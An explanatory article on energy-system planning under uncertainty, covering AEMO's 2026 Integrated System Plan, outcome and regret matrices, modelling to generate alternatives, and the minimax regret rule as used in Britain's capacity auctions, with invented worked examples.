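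The second step is to identify which projects need a decision now. AEMO publishes a new plan every two years, so a new project can wait for the next plan if it is not needed until two or more years after the earliest date it could be ready. Project 3 could be ready in 2032–33. It is needed then in Scenarios B and C, but not until 2035–36 in Scenario A, so a planner who expected A could leave the decision for later. In Scenario D, Project 4 is needed in 2033–34 but could be ready in 2030–31, so it can wait too. Project 1 was already under way from an earlier plan, and in all four scenarios it is needed on the date its developer has proposed.

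AEMO then merges the plans that share the same near-term projects. The plans for Scenarios A and D both include Projects 1 and 2 now, so they become a single candidate. Scenario B gives a second candidate (Projects 1, 2 and 3) and Scenario C a third (Projects 1 and 3). A candidate fixes only these near-term projects. After building Projects 1 and 2, the grid company can add Project 3 in 2035–36 under Scenario A, or Project 4 instead under Scenario D.

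This makes AEMO's candidates more realistic than a plan that prescribes every investment to 2050, because the company can respond to what it learns later. It also narrows the dispute to whether to commit to Projects 2 and 3, since everyone can agree on Project 1.

AEMO starts with these three candidates and adds two kinds of variation. In one, a company does early work on a disputed project, such as design and approvals, without committing to build it. In the other, a project is deferred. Some of these added plans may not be the best in any scenario, and a matrix built only from optimised plans would leave them out, so adding them partly corrects that weakness. For the 2026 plan, AEMO tested around 1,000 combinations of generation, storage, network and consumer investment across its three scenarios.

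### Different plans at almost the same cost

The optimal plan is often only slightly better than the alternatives. In the coal and gas example, serving a megawatt of demand for 4,400 hours a year costs $388,000 with coal and $408,000 with gas, so coal is optimal even though gas costs only about 5% more. If the running cost of gas plant, which is uncertain, were $65 per megawatt-hour instead of $70, a 7% reduction, gas would cost $386,000 and the model would switch entirely to gas, though the total cost would barely change.

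This happens because the solution to a linear problem lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans, and a slight change in prices can shift it to a distant corner. Keepin and Wynne demonstrated the problem in 1984 in an analysis of well-known global energy scenarios. It matters a great deal for technologies with unknown future costs. *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* concludes that the spread in one widely used set of American cost projections is too wide for anyone to predict confidently which technologies will dominate the cheapest carbon-free system.

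The cheapest plan may also be poor on things the model leaves out. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, give a small example with two quantities. When the model maximises the first, it reaches 100 but the second is only 1. If the planner accepts 99 for the first, the second can rise to 100. The second could represent public support for a new line, which matters to whoever has to get it built but is not in the cost formula.

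A technique called modelling to generate alternatives searches for such plans systematically. The modeller first finds the lowest cost, then turns cost from the goal into a limit:

cost of plan ≤ (1 + s) × lowest cost

where s is the permitted margin, often 10%. Within that limit, the computer looks for a plan as different as possible from those it has already found. It does this by penalising technologies that were prominent in earlier plans, or by pushing one technology as high or as low as the limit allows.

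De Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *The optimal is not always the best*, applied the technique to a carbon-neutral Portugal in 2050. They generated 260 alternative designs within 10% of the lowest cost. Eighty came from a search for variety, and the other 180 came from searches that also maximized or minimized the use of one of nine assets, such as offshore wind, rooftop solar or batteries. They estimated each design's effects on climate, land, water, ecosystems and materials. Some designs had environmental impacts up to 50% lower than those of the cheapest design, and designs that relied more on wind than on solar panels and batteries consistently did better. For all of Europe, Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, found 441 workable designs within the same margin.

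However, a 10% margin on AEMO's A$106 billion of capital investment would be over A$10 billion, and consumers might reasonably object. Results from Schricker and colleagues, who required each plan to stay within the margin in every scenario, suggest that a smaller margin preserves much of the choice. With a margin of 3.5%, the range of possible capacities for each technology was on average about 60% as wide as with 10%. But much of that range consisted of surplus plant, which the model added on top of other plant and hardly used, so the width of these ranges overstates how much choice planners have.

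The alternatives are most useful for what they have in common. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) uses the terms "must-haves" for investments that appear in every near-optimal plan and "must-avoids" for those that appear in none. A planner can commit to a must-have with more confidence than to an investment that appears only in the cheapest plan. But each search uses one set of assumptions, so a must-have in one scenario may be unnecessary in another.

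### What Britain spent, and what it could have spent

Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, tested how closely a real electricity system followed the optimum. She modelled the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2014, using historical demand and, as far as records allowed, the technology and fuel prices that companies had faced. She then used the same method to price the power stations that Britain built and compared the totals.

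By 2014, the actual system had cost 16% more than the optimum at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. To check whether errors in the data could explain the gap, she repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate with different costs, demand and technical assumptions. The gap ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one.

The largest difference was in gas-fired stations, which British companies built rapidly in the early 1990s, while the model's plan had fewer of them and more coal and nuclear plants. This was partly because the model assumed perfect foresight, so its plan took account of a rise in gas prices after 2000 that investors could not have known about. It was also partly because the regulator wanted new companies in a market dominated by coal, and let regional suppliers pass the cost of gas-fired power on to customers, despite evidence that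 it could be more expensive than power from the stations it replaced. The model also left out the costs of air pollution and long-term nuclear waste, which made coal and nuclear power look cheaper than they were.

The 16% is probably too high a measure of how far Britain strayed. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues list Trutnevyte's study among the studies that count the full cost of an asset when it is built. Britain built many wind farms and other renewable plant after 2005, so the comparison includes their whole cost but only a few years of their output. The model also included no climate policy, and it let capacity shrink because its data already showed the fall in demand after 2008. These differences may help explain why the gap was only 5% in 2004 and then tripled at the lower rate. The study also covers only one country during an unusual period, when the government was privatising the industry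 and opening it to competition.

Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal plans, allowing costs up to 23% above the minimum at the lower discount rate. Across these plans, the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. She found the near-optimal plans bracketed what happened better than the single cheapest plan. This is weaker support for the technique than it sounds, because she set the 23% limit from the largest gap between actual and optimal costs, which a planner in 1990 would have had to guess.

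When a planner compares investments, a gap between the model and reality matters if it affects some plans more than others. AEMO faces this problem because it plans transmission lines, while other companies decide whether to build most of the power stations that would use them. In the model, those companies build whatever minimises the cost of the whole system. If they instead prefer gas-fired power stations near the cities, as British companies preferred gas to coal, a line to a remote wind region will be worth less than the cheapest plan implies.

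## Filling in and reading the outcome matrix

Optimisation gives each plan's cost only in the scenario it was designed for. Cross-evaluation fills in the rest of the matrix by calculating what each plan would cost in the other scenarios.

### Putting a plan into another scenario

To fill one cell, the planner starts with the plan's near-term investments, meaning those that need a decision now. The planner fixes them in the capacity expansion model, which can then neither drop nor postpone them, and swaps in the demand, prices and policies of the other scenario. The model chooses everything else at the lowest cost, from later power stations to hourly output, and the total goes in the cell. In symbols,

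cᵢⱼ = min over y of C(xᵢ, y, sⱼ)

where xᵢ stands for the near-term investments of plan i, y for all later decisions, sⱼ for scenario j and C for the total cost.

AEMO fills in its matrix this way, recalculating the cheapest generation, storage and later lines around each candidate's near-term projects.

A planner could instead freeze the whole plan, including the power stations scheduled for 2040. A company that planned for high demand would then keep adding stations even if demand stayed low, and one that planned for low demand would run short of power if demand rose. Freezing can never lower the cost in a cell, because a model that is free to change later investments does so only when that costs less than keeping the original schedule. In a plan's own scenario, the cost is the same either way, because the original schedule is already the cheapest. A frozen matrix therefore tends to show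 larger regrets and makes plans look riskier than they would be for a company that can change course.

Letting the model adapt understates the cost of a wrong choice, because the model still has perfect foresight for everything after the near-term investments. A real company would waste money before it recognised that demand was stalling. The true cost usually lies between the adaptive and frozen figures.

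The results also depend on how many years of investment the planner treats as near-term. If the planner fixes only the next two years, the plans in a column tend to cost nearly the same, because the model can adjust almost everything afterwards. Fixing fifteen years gives something close to a frozen matrix.

### Three lines and three levels of demand

Suppose a grid company must decide this year whether to build a small, medium or large transmission line to a remote, windy region. Demand could turn out low, central or high, and each size is the cheapest choice in one of these scenarios. The invented costs below are in billions of dollars and cover building and running the whole power system over the planning period.

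| Cost | Low demand | Central demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Medium | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| Large | 17 | 17 | 18 |

The top right corner is 30 because the company builds the small line, demand grows, and the cities have to burn expensive gas until the company can add a second line. The cost would be higher if it could never add one. The 17 in the bottom left corner includes the cost of a large line that carries little power.

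The lowest costs in the three columns are 10, 14 and 18. Subtracting them from every figure in their columns gives the regrets:

| Regret | Low demand | Central demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Large | 7 | 3 | 0 |

### What the cells can show

The diagonal of the cost table (10, 14, 18) holds the results of the original optimisation, and each figure should be the lowest in its column. If Medium had cost 9 under low demand, the optimisation would have failed to find the cheapest low-demand plan. The diagonal also shows how much of the cost comes from the scenario itself, since even a company that guessed correctly would pay 8 more under high demand than under low.

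Each column shows how the plans compare under the same conditions. Under low demand, Small is the cheapest plan, followed by Medium and then Large. Under high demand, the order is reversed. Under central demand, the costs of all three plans are within 3 of one another. A planner who looked only at that column might conclude that the choice hardly mattered and pick Small because it was the easiest to finance.

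A row shows how the cost of one plan changes with demand. Small ranges from 10 to 30, but Large only from 17 to 18. Large's steady cost would help a company set its budget, but it doesn't make Large a good plan, because under low demand it costs 7 more than the cheapest plan. A lower cost within a row also doesn't mean the plan was a better choice. Medium costs 12 under low demand and 14 under central demand, yet its regret is 2 under low demand and zero under central demand. Under Small and Medium, serving more customers costs more, and regret removes that effect by comparing each plan with the best one available in the same conditions.

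One plan dominates another if it costs no more in any scenario and less in at least one. Medium would dominate a fourth plan costing 13, 15 and 22. The company could discard that plan without deciding how likely each scenario was or how much risk to accept. It can't discard any of the original three this way, since each is the cheapest in at least one scenario. A plan that is never the cheapest can also survive, because a single rival must match or beat it in every scenario to dominate it. The test covers only the scenarios in the matrix, so a dominated plan might still be the cheapest in a scenario the matrix leaves out.

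Building too little carries a larger penalty than building too much. Small has a regret of 12 under high demand, while Large has a regret of 7 under low demand. Most of the protection against high demand comes from moving from Small to Medium, which costs an extra 2 if demand is low but saves 2 if it is central and 9 if it is high. Moving from Medium to Large saves only 3 more under high demand, and costs an extra 5 under low demand and 3 under central demand.

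Real costs may not be skewed in the same direction. For the American utilities whose demand forecasts proved too high in the 1970s, the danger was building too much. The result also depends on how planners value things without a market price. AEMO, for example, uses standard values to convert power cuts and emissions into dollars. Assigning a higher cost to power cuts would make Small look worse under high demand but would probably change the other cells little.

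Some investments may appear in every plan. If Small, Medium and Large all included the same new substation, the company could start on it at once, whichever line it preferred. But the matrix can't show whether the substation is worth building, because every plan includes its cost, which therefore cancels out of every regret. To test that, the planner would have to add a row for a plan without it.

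### Benefits instead of costs

AEMO reports a plan's benefits relative to a baseline called the counterfactual. In the counterfactual, nobody builds transmission beyond the lines already under way, and more power stations and storage make up the difference. A plan's net benefit in a scenario is the cost of the counterfactual in that scenario minus the cost of the plan.

Suppose that in the invented example, building no line at all would cost 18 under low demand, 24 under central demand and 40 under high demand. The benefits would then be:

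| Net benefit | Low demand | Central demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Medium | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| Large | 1 | 7 | 22 |

The regrets are the same as before. Under high demand, Small is 12 worse than Large whether the planner compares benefits (22 − 10) or costs (30 − 18), because each benefit in the column is 40 minus the corresponding cost.

Benefits are easier to misread, however. Medium has a net benefit of 10 under central demand, but the company would lose only 2 of that by building Small instead. All nine benefits are positive, so any of the lines is better than no line, but that doesn't help much in choosing between them. If the planner had used a worse counterfactual, every benefit would have been larger, but the choice would have been just as hard.

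### The 2026 Australian matrix

AEMO's 2026 matrix has 102 cells, covering 34 candidates in three scenarios, plus a counterfactual for each scenario. To find the cheapest plan for each scenario, AEMO started with all the promising transmission projects at their earliest possible dates. It then delayed, removed, split or replaced projects, recalculating the rest of the system each time, and started the next round from the best result. This method, called branch and bound, saves time by abandoning groups of combinations that cannot beat the best one found so far. After seven rounds, AEMO varied these three cheapest plans to produce the 34 candidates.

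For Step Change, the central scenario, AEMO gives these totals to 2050:

| A$ billion, present value | Chosen path | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised capital cost | 106 | 123 |
| Fuel and operating cost | 77 | 89 |
| Total | 183 | 212 |

The chosen path therefore saves about A$29 billion in this scenario, before counting the value of lower emissions. New transmission accounts for only A$6 billion of the capital cost. Without it, the country would need far more solar, wind, storage and, above all, gas-fired power stations, and would have to capture and bury much of the carbon dioxide from the gas. AEMO's counterfactual leaves out the cost of pipelines and storage sites for that carbon dioxide, and this omission probably understates the benefit of the new lines.

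Weighted by AEMO's scenario weights, the average net benefit is A$28 billion, made up of A$26 billion in avoided costs and A$2 billion for lower emissions. This is slightly below the Step Change figure because the benefit falls further below that figure in Slower Growth than it rises above it in Accelerated Transition. Those two scenarios each have a weight of 27%, so every A$1 billion of difference between the fall and the rise lowers the average by A$270 million. In the invented example, the rise is larger than the fall for Medium, whose benefit falls by 4 when demand is low and rises by 9 when it is high.

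### Two rankings and a choice

AEMO ranks its candidates once by the weighted average of their net benefits, which it calls the risk-neutral ranking, and once by their regrets, which is the risk-averse ranking. In the version of the second ranking that AEMO calls "Least-Worst Weighted Regrets", planners multiply each regret by the weight of its scenario, find each candidate's largest weighted regret, and put the candidate with the smallest one first. The weighting makes the same regret count for less in an unlikely scenario than in a likely one.

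Applied to the invented example, with 46% on central demand and 27% on each of the others, the two rankings work out as follows:

| | Average cost | Largest weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 18.2 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 15.4 | 0.8 |
| Large | 17.3 | 1.9 |

Medium comes first in both rankings, but the rankings can differ. When they do, AEMO's rules allow it to choose a slightly more expensive path if it can show that the path is more resilient, as long as the path still has a positive net benefit in the most likely scenario. In 2026, AEMO chose the candidate with the lowest cost.

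The chosen path includes twelve transmission projects that companies should start work on now, adding 1,660 kilometres of line over twelve years. Five of these were already in that category in the 2024 plan, five had been marked for later and two are new. Other projects can wait because their value depends on the scenario. The Northern Transmission Project in South Australia, for example, brings its greatest benefits in Accelerated Transition, especially if industrial demand grows strongly. An expansion in Tasmania, also deferred, is worthwhile in the same scenario.

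Some of these judgements will probably change. Of the thirteen projects that AEMO wanted started in 2024, four no longer need an early start, and one of those is no longer on the path. AEMO moved an extra link between Queensland and New South Wales back to the later group, for example, because it had lowered its estimate of how flexibly Queensland's coal stations could run and had added newly committed batteries to the model. Revisions like this support the practice of committing only to near-term investments, and they also show that two years of new information can overturn a decision that looked urgent.

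### What the matrix takes for granted

More than half of Australia's planned new transmission isn't tested in the matrix. About 3,500 of the 6,000 kilometres belong to eight projects that are already under construction or well advanced. They appear in all 34 candidates and in the counterfactual, like the substation in the invented example. The newest of the eight is a line to the New England renewable energy zone in New South Wales, due to open in January 2034. In May 2026 the state government wrote to AEMO about the project's progress, and AEMO then moved it into the well-advanced group without retesting whether it should go ahead.

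Including the line in the calculation is reasonable if it is nearly finished, because the company can't recover the money it has spent. For a line that won't open until 2034, it might have been worth running the calculation without it.

Financing costs also favour transmission more than before. AEMO used to assume a 7% cost of capital for all electricity infrastructure. In 2026, after consultation, it lowered the rate for transmission to 3% and set rates of 7% to 12% for generation and storage. A line that costs A$100 million, paid off in equal annual payments over its 50-year life, now costs A$3.9 million a year, compared with A$7.2 million at the old rate. This makes every candidate with many new lines cheaper relative to the counterfactual, which relies on extra generation and storage.

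AEMO made the change because transmission companies have regulated revenues, which lowers the risk to their investors. But part of that risk passes to customers, who may have to keep paying for a line that turns out too large. The cost of capital doesn't include that possibility, so planners have to test for it by including at least one scenario with little use for the line.

The counterfactual also changed between the draft plan in December 2025 and the final one in June 2026. The weighted net benefit rose from A$24 billion to A$28 billion, which AEMO attributes mainly to a change in how it models the years before 2030. The model now gives priority to wind farms, solar farms and batteries that have applied for a grid connection, before it can add hypothetical ones. The locations of these projects make the grid more congested if nobody builds new lines. As in the invented example, the increase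 came largely from a worse counterfactual, so it is weak evidence that the chosen path improved relative to rival paths.

### Testing the leading candidates

AEMO ran its six sensitivities on only the leading candidates, not the whole matrix. These tests varied assumptions about energy efficiency, the coordination of household batteries and electric cars, industrial demand, and delays in building generation and transmission. None of the results led AEMO to change its choice.

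For energy efficiency, it considered what would happen if current government policies did not continue. Improvements would be about 35% smaller than forecast, and the total cost of the power system would rise by almost A$10 billion. That rise is a movement along one row of the matrix. If every candidate became A$10 billion more expensive, the regrets and the choice between lines would stay the same.

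The test of higher demand from data centres and other industry is more relevant to the decision. AEMO found that the higher demand made little difference to how the candidates compared, and that the chosen path remained "close to least cost". The wording suggests that another candidate was slightly cheaper in that test, which would give the chosen path a small regret.

AEMO's test of delays assumed that companies would build faster than they have so far, but more slowly than the plan requires, and that project costs would rise by 30% on average. The planned lines became more valuable under these assumptions. Coal stations stayed open longer and gas stations ran more, and the lines helped to share the renewable power that was available. But the test slowed all kinds of project together, so it doesn't show what would happen if the lines were finished on time and the wind farms were never built.

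### Criticism of the 2026 plan

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) checks whether AEMO has explained its reasoning, but does not judge whether the plan is right. In its *Review report* (January 2026), the AER found that it could not trace the draft plan's results back to the inputs that had changed since 2024. It also could not see how AEMO had narrowed about 2,000 possible paths to the draft's 23 candidates, or which paths AEMO had compared in each scenario. The shortlisting matters because a path dropped early gets no row in the matrix, so nobody can calculate its regret.

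The regulator also questioned the draft's test of delays. By 2034–35, wind capacity had grown by 7,000 megawatts more in that test than in the chosen path under Step Change, even though AEMO had assumed higher costs and slower construction in the test. There may be a good explanation, and the regulator asked AEMO to provide it.

Another complaint was that AEMO asked stakeholders whether the Northern Transmission Project should start soon without giving them the most relevant figures. The draft left out the analysis it had given for other projects, including their regrets and the effect of removing them from the plan one at a time.

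AEMO answered the review in an addendum to the draft and consulted on it. The final plan describes the seven rounds of searching and explains why the Northern Transmission Project can wait. AEMO still wants ElectraNet, the company proposing the project, to finish its own assessment, which indicates benefits in a wider range of conditions. AEMO also argues that stopping and restarting talks with local communities could damage their trust. The matrix includes neither this possible loss of trust nor the value of keeping the project ready in case industrial demand grows rapidly.

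The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocacy group, used its *Submission to the AEMO’s Draft 2026 Integrated System Plan* to ask AEMO to call its choice an optimal transmission path, because it compares only transmission projects, and to remove claims about "savings" that might mislead consumers. The first request is largely fair. AEMO recalculates generation and storage for each candidate, but it takes rooftop solar, household batteries and energy efficiency as given, so no candidate could replace a transmission line with a programme to insulate homes. The final plan states that the A$28 billion in savings is measured against a future without further transmission, but a reader could still easily mistake it for a fall in electricity bills or for the advantage of the chosen path over the next-best candidate.

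Other critics want different columns. In a submission to AEMC's review of the planning framework, the Centre for Independent Studies (2026) repeats its objection that AEMO treats government policy as "essentially infallible". This means that no column in the matrix shows the regret of building for a target that governments miss.

AEMO's *2026 ISP Consumer Panel* recommends adding another missing scenario to the 2028 plan, in which new technology allows much more electricity to be generated and stored locally, on an upgraded distribution network. Some of the large power stations and transmission lines in the current plan would then be unnecessary. That column would be a harder test than Slower Growth of whether AEMO is building too much, because in Slower Growth people also invest less in their own solar panels and batteries.

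## Choosing by minimax regret

AEMO uses scenario weights to help rank its candidates, but many planners would rather not say how likely each scenario is. Two mid-twentieth-century rules let them choose a row of the outcome matrix without assigning probabilities.

### The Wald and Savage rules

The older rule carries the name of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked on statistical decisions in the 1940s. The planner finds the largest cost in each row and picks the plan for which it is smallest:

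choose the plan i with the smallest maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

The American statistician Leonard Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, applied the same idea to regret:

choose the plan i with the smallest maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

Savage's rule is minimax regret, which British energy planners call least worst regret. In the invented example of three transmission lines, the two rules lead to different choices:

| | Largest cost | Largest regret |
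|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 12 |
| Medium | 21 | 3 |
| Large | 18 | 7 |

The company builds Large under Wald's rule and Medium under Savage's. All three plans cost most when demand is high, so Wald's rule uses only that column. Large costs 5 more than Medium if demand is low, but that difference doesn't affect the choice under Wald's rule.

Wald's rule can also depend on costs that the decision does not affect. Suppose demand is low because homes switch to hydrogen heating, and the hydrogen pipelines add 20 to every low-demand cost. Those costs become 30, 32 and 37, and Wald's rule now favours Small. The regrets stay the same, so Savage's rule still favours Medium. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes the same objection using the example of British hydrogen heating.

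They also compared the rules on random matrices with three plans, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The chosen plan cost 0.343 on average under Wald's rule and 0.329 under Savage's. Picking the plan with the lowest average cost gave 0.325, the best possible result. Savage's rule therefore lost very little in this test, although real costs are not random numbers and real scenarios are seldom equally likely.

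### Why planners adopted it

Since 2014, Britain has held auctions that pay companies to have power stations available in a future winter. National Grid had to recommend how much capacity to buy, but its model gave a different figure for every scenario and sensitivity. The Panel of Technical Experts, four energy specialists appointed by the government to check the work, suggested minimax regret, according to its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2014). National Grid raised the idea at industry workshops and then adopted it. The panel described the rule as a well-proven way to make a rational choice from limited information, suited to someone with a low appetite for risk.

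National Grid had an incentive to be cautious, because power cuts would damage its reputation while consumers would pay for any surplus capacity. The panel watched for this conflict of interest but found no sign that the company had exploited it.

Anderson (2022), in *Energy system planning using minimax regret*, a talk to energy researchers, set out the wider case for the rule. Much of the uncertainty is about what governments will decide, and planners can't easily assign probabilities to that. Planning decisions can also make or lose individual companies a great deal of money, so planners want a fixed procedure that protects them from accusations of favouritism. And people often judge a decision by asking, in Anderson's words, "How bad will this decision look after the fact". By his account, National Grid was then using the rule for all its decisions, including its annual choice of which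 network projects to start.

### Two scenarios settle the answer

When a planner uses minimax regret to choose a single quantity, such as how many gigawatts of capacity to buy, two scenarios determine the answer, however many are in the set and even though the method gives none of them a weight. Zachary (2016) proved this in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* for convex cost curves, which here means that each extra gigawatt saves less than the one before.

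To see why, plot regret against the quantity x, with one curve for each scenario. Each curve touches zero at the quantity that is best in its scenario and rises on either side. The worst regret at any x is the height of the highest curve there. Call the point where that height is smallest x*. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At least one curve is the highest at x*. Suppose it slopes upwards, so that buying a little less would reduce the regret in that scenario.
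2. Another curve must be equally high at x* and slope downwards. Otherwise the planner could reduce the worst regret by buying a little less, and x* would not be the best choice.
3. Because the curves are convex, the first keeps rising to the right of x* and the second keeps rising to the left. Even with only these two scenarios, any move away from x* would increase the worst regret, so x* is still the answer.

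The result stays the same if the planner deletes all the other scenarios or changes them in any way that keeps their regret at x* no higher than that of these two.

Much the same thing happens in the invented example, although it has three separate plans instead of a continuous choice. If the planner deletes the central column, the largest regrets are still 12, 3 and 7. The central scenario therefore has no influence on the choice here, even though AEMO's stakeholders gave their central scenario the most weight.

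### Britain's capacity decision of 2015

Zachary applied his theorem to National Grid's 2015 recommendation, which covered the winter of 2019–20. National Grid had modelled five main scenarios and 14 sensitivities. For each of these 19 cases, the cost of buying x megawatts was

Cᵢ(x) = £17,000 × Uᵢ(x) + £49,000 × x

where Uᵢ(x) is the number of megawatt-hours of demand that the system would be expected to fall short by over the winter. The £17,000 is the value of lost load, an estimate of what consumers lose for each megawatt-hour they don't receive. The £49,000 is the yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity. An extra megawatt is therefore worth buying if the system would need it for more than about 2.9 hours a year (49,000 ÷ 17,000). This is close to the official British standard, which allows an average of three hours of shortage a year.

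Maximum regret was lowest at 47.8 gigawatts, where the regret curves for the sensitivities "Slow Progression Low Demand" and "Consumer Power Cold" crossed. The latter assumed a severe winter. National Grid recommended 47.9 gigawatts because it considered only 19 possible amounts, each just sufficient for one of the cases. The main scenarios, on which it had consulted widely, had no effect on the result. National Grid excluded the government's scenario from the final calculation to keep its advice independent, but including it would have made no difference.

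The cold-winter sensitivity was already in dispute. It assumed a repeat of the weather of 2010–11, and the Panel of Technical Experts, in its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015), objected to giving it the same standing as the other cases. The three-hour standard is an average over many winters, including severe ones, so the panel thought National Grid was counting severe winters twice and buying too much capacity. National Grid replied that a three-hour average could mean nine years without any shortage and a tenth with thirty hours of it. The panel answered that cold spells come with some warning, and that operators can manage most shortages without cutting anyone off. It accepted that weighting the cases differently would not have changed that year's recommendation much. Still, the dispute mattered because, by Zachary's result, the cold winter was one of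 only two cases that determined the choice.

### Why equal probabilities gave nearly the same figure

Zachary also calculated how much capacity would minimise the expected cost if the planner treated the cases as equally likely:

| Method | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, all 19 cases | 47.8 |
| Equal probabilities, five main scenarios | 47.7 |
| Equal probabilities, four main scenarios (without the government's) | 48.0 |
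| Equal probabilities, all 19 cases | 48.0 |
| Equal probabilities, 18 cases (without the government's) | 48.1 |

The close agreement comes from the shape of the cost curves. As capacity increases, unmet demand falls roughly exponentially, and at about the same rate λ in every case. The cost in case i is then roughly bᵢe^(−λx) + cx, where c is the price of capacity and bᵢ measures how severe the shortages are. A planner who minimises expected cost buys

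x = (1/λ) ln(λb̄/c)

where b̄ is the average severity, Σ pᵢbᵢ. Minimax regret leads to the same formula, but with

b̄ = (b_max − b_min) / (ln b_max − ln b_min)

which depends only on the mildest and the most severe case.

If shortages are ten times as severe in the worst case as in the mildest, this b̄ is 3.9 times the mildest value. A planner would get the same average by giving the worst case a probability of 32% and the mildest 68%. Zachary found the same probabilities by numerical trial when he looked for weights on the two extreme sensitivities that would reproduce 47.8 gigawatts.

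When a set has many cases and their best capacities are evenly spaced, the average of those capacities is close to the minimax regret value. National Grid's cases were spread fairly evenly, so the two methods agreed. If most of them had been near the low end, equal probabilities would have given a lower figure, while minimax regret would still have given 47.8.

With a short list of separate plans, there may be no probabilities that justify the minimax choice. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, three plans have these costs in scenarios A, B and C, which are also their regrets:

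| | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Plan 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The rule selects Plan 1. But Plan 1 has a lower expected cost than Plan 3 only if the probability of A is above 75%, and Plan 2 is then much cheaper than either.

In the British case, the value of lost load affected the recommendation more than the choice of rule did. Lowering the value from £17,000 to £10,000 would have cut the recommendation by 0.9 gigawatts, saving £44 million a year. The figures in Zachary's comparison differ by at most 0.4 gigawatts. The panel thought £17,000 was too high for many shortages, because an operator can first take cheaper steps, such as slightly reducing the voltage.

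The government also held back 2,500 megawatts for a later auction, a year before the winter in question. National Grid's *Adjustment to Demand Curve* (2015) recommended a further cut of 735 megawatts, mainly because some power stations planned to keep running without a capacity contract. This left a target of 44,665 megawatts for the main auction. With so much capacity left for the later auction, the government could fairly easily have corrected an error of a few hundred megawatts made in 2015.

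National Grid examined its sensitivities more thoroughly in 2017, building on Zachary's analysis, and the recommendation held up. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2019) again accepted the rule. By 2021, however, the panel was concerned about how extreme the two deciding cases were.

### Plans with several parts

Grid planners usually have to choose many quantities at once. Anderson and Zachary extended the theorem to plans with n continuous quantities and showed that at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Any change to the best plan must increase the regret in at least one of these scenarios. With one quantity, the planner can only buy more or less, and two scenarios are enough to rule out both. A planner setting ten capacities against 1,000 scenarios would get the same answer from at most eleven of them. The result requires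 a unique best plan and regret functions without separate local minima.

Adding scenarios from the middle of the range often doesn't change which investment the planner chooses. If the scenarios differ only in how much demand each region has, and a plan's costs depend on the gap between demand and capacity, the planner can drop any scenario whose demands are a weighted average of the others'. A set of fifty such scenarios may therefore lead to the same investment as a set of five.

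Yes-or-no decisions have no such limit. Anderson and Zachary constructed a case with three projects (X, Y and Z) and five scenarios in which the rule rejects all three projects. Removing one scenario changes the choice, and the new choice depends on which one the planner removes:

| Scenario removed | Projects selected |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| A | X and Y |
| B | X, Y and Z |
| C | X and Z |
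| D | Y |
| E | Z |

The result can also depend on whether planners assess projects separately or together. In another of their examples, two identical projects each have a largest regret of 4 if skipped and 3 if built, so a planner who assesses them separately builds both. When the planner assesses them together, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building just one, so only one goes ahead. Building one is a reasonable way to spread the risk, but a planner who reviewed the projects on different days would build both.

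### Adding a scenario

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth scenario to the invented example, in which demand is very high and the three lines cost 48, 34 and 24. The regrets become:

| Regret | Low | Central | High | Very high | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Large | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Adding the very high demand scenario changes the minimax regret choice from Medium to Large, even without evidence that such demand is likely. If the company instead ranked plans by average cost and kept AEMO's weights for the original three scenarios in proportion, Large would overtake Medium only if very high demand had a probability above 16%.

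Minimax regret's dependence on extreme scenarios undermines the claim that the rule is objective. *Decision making for future energy systems*, a report by Dent, French and Zachary for the regulator Ofgem, points out that choosing these scenarios is itself a judgement. Analysts remote from the decision-makers may make that judgement, sometimes adding a scenario just to fill out the range. Some analysts also mistakenly believe that every plan they compare has to be the best in some scenario, so they invent scenarios to justify plans they want to include. A scenario added for either reason can determine which plan minimax regret selects.

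Extreme scenarios may describe real dangers, so leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. If very high demand is a serious possibility, the first matrix should have included it, and the company should at least consider Large. But minimax regret gives the planner no way to include a danger without treating it as seriously as every other scenario.

### Adding a plan nobody would build

Take the original three scenarios again, and add a fourth plan that costs 30 under low demand, 30 under central demand and 10 under high demand:

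| Regret | Low | Central | High | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Large | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Fourth plan | 20 | 16 | 0 | 20 |

The choice again moves from Medium to Large, although the fourth plan ties for last. The fourth plan costs 10 under high demand, which lowers the benchmark there from 18 and adds 8 to the regret of each original plan. Medium's largest regret rises from 3 to 11, while Large's rises only from 7 to 8 because its largest regret previously came from low demand.

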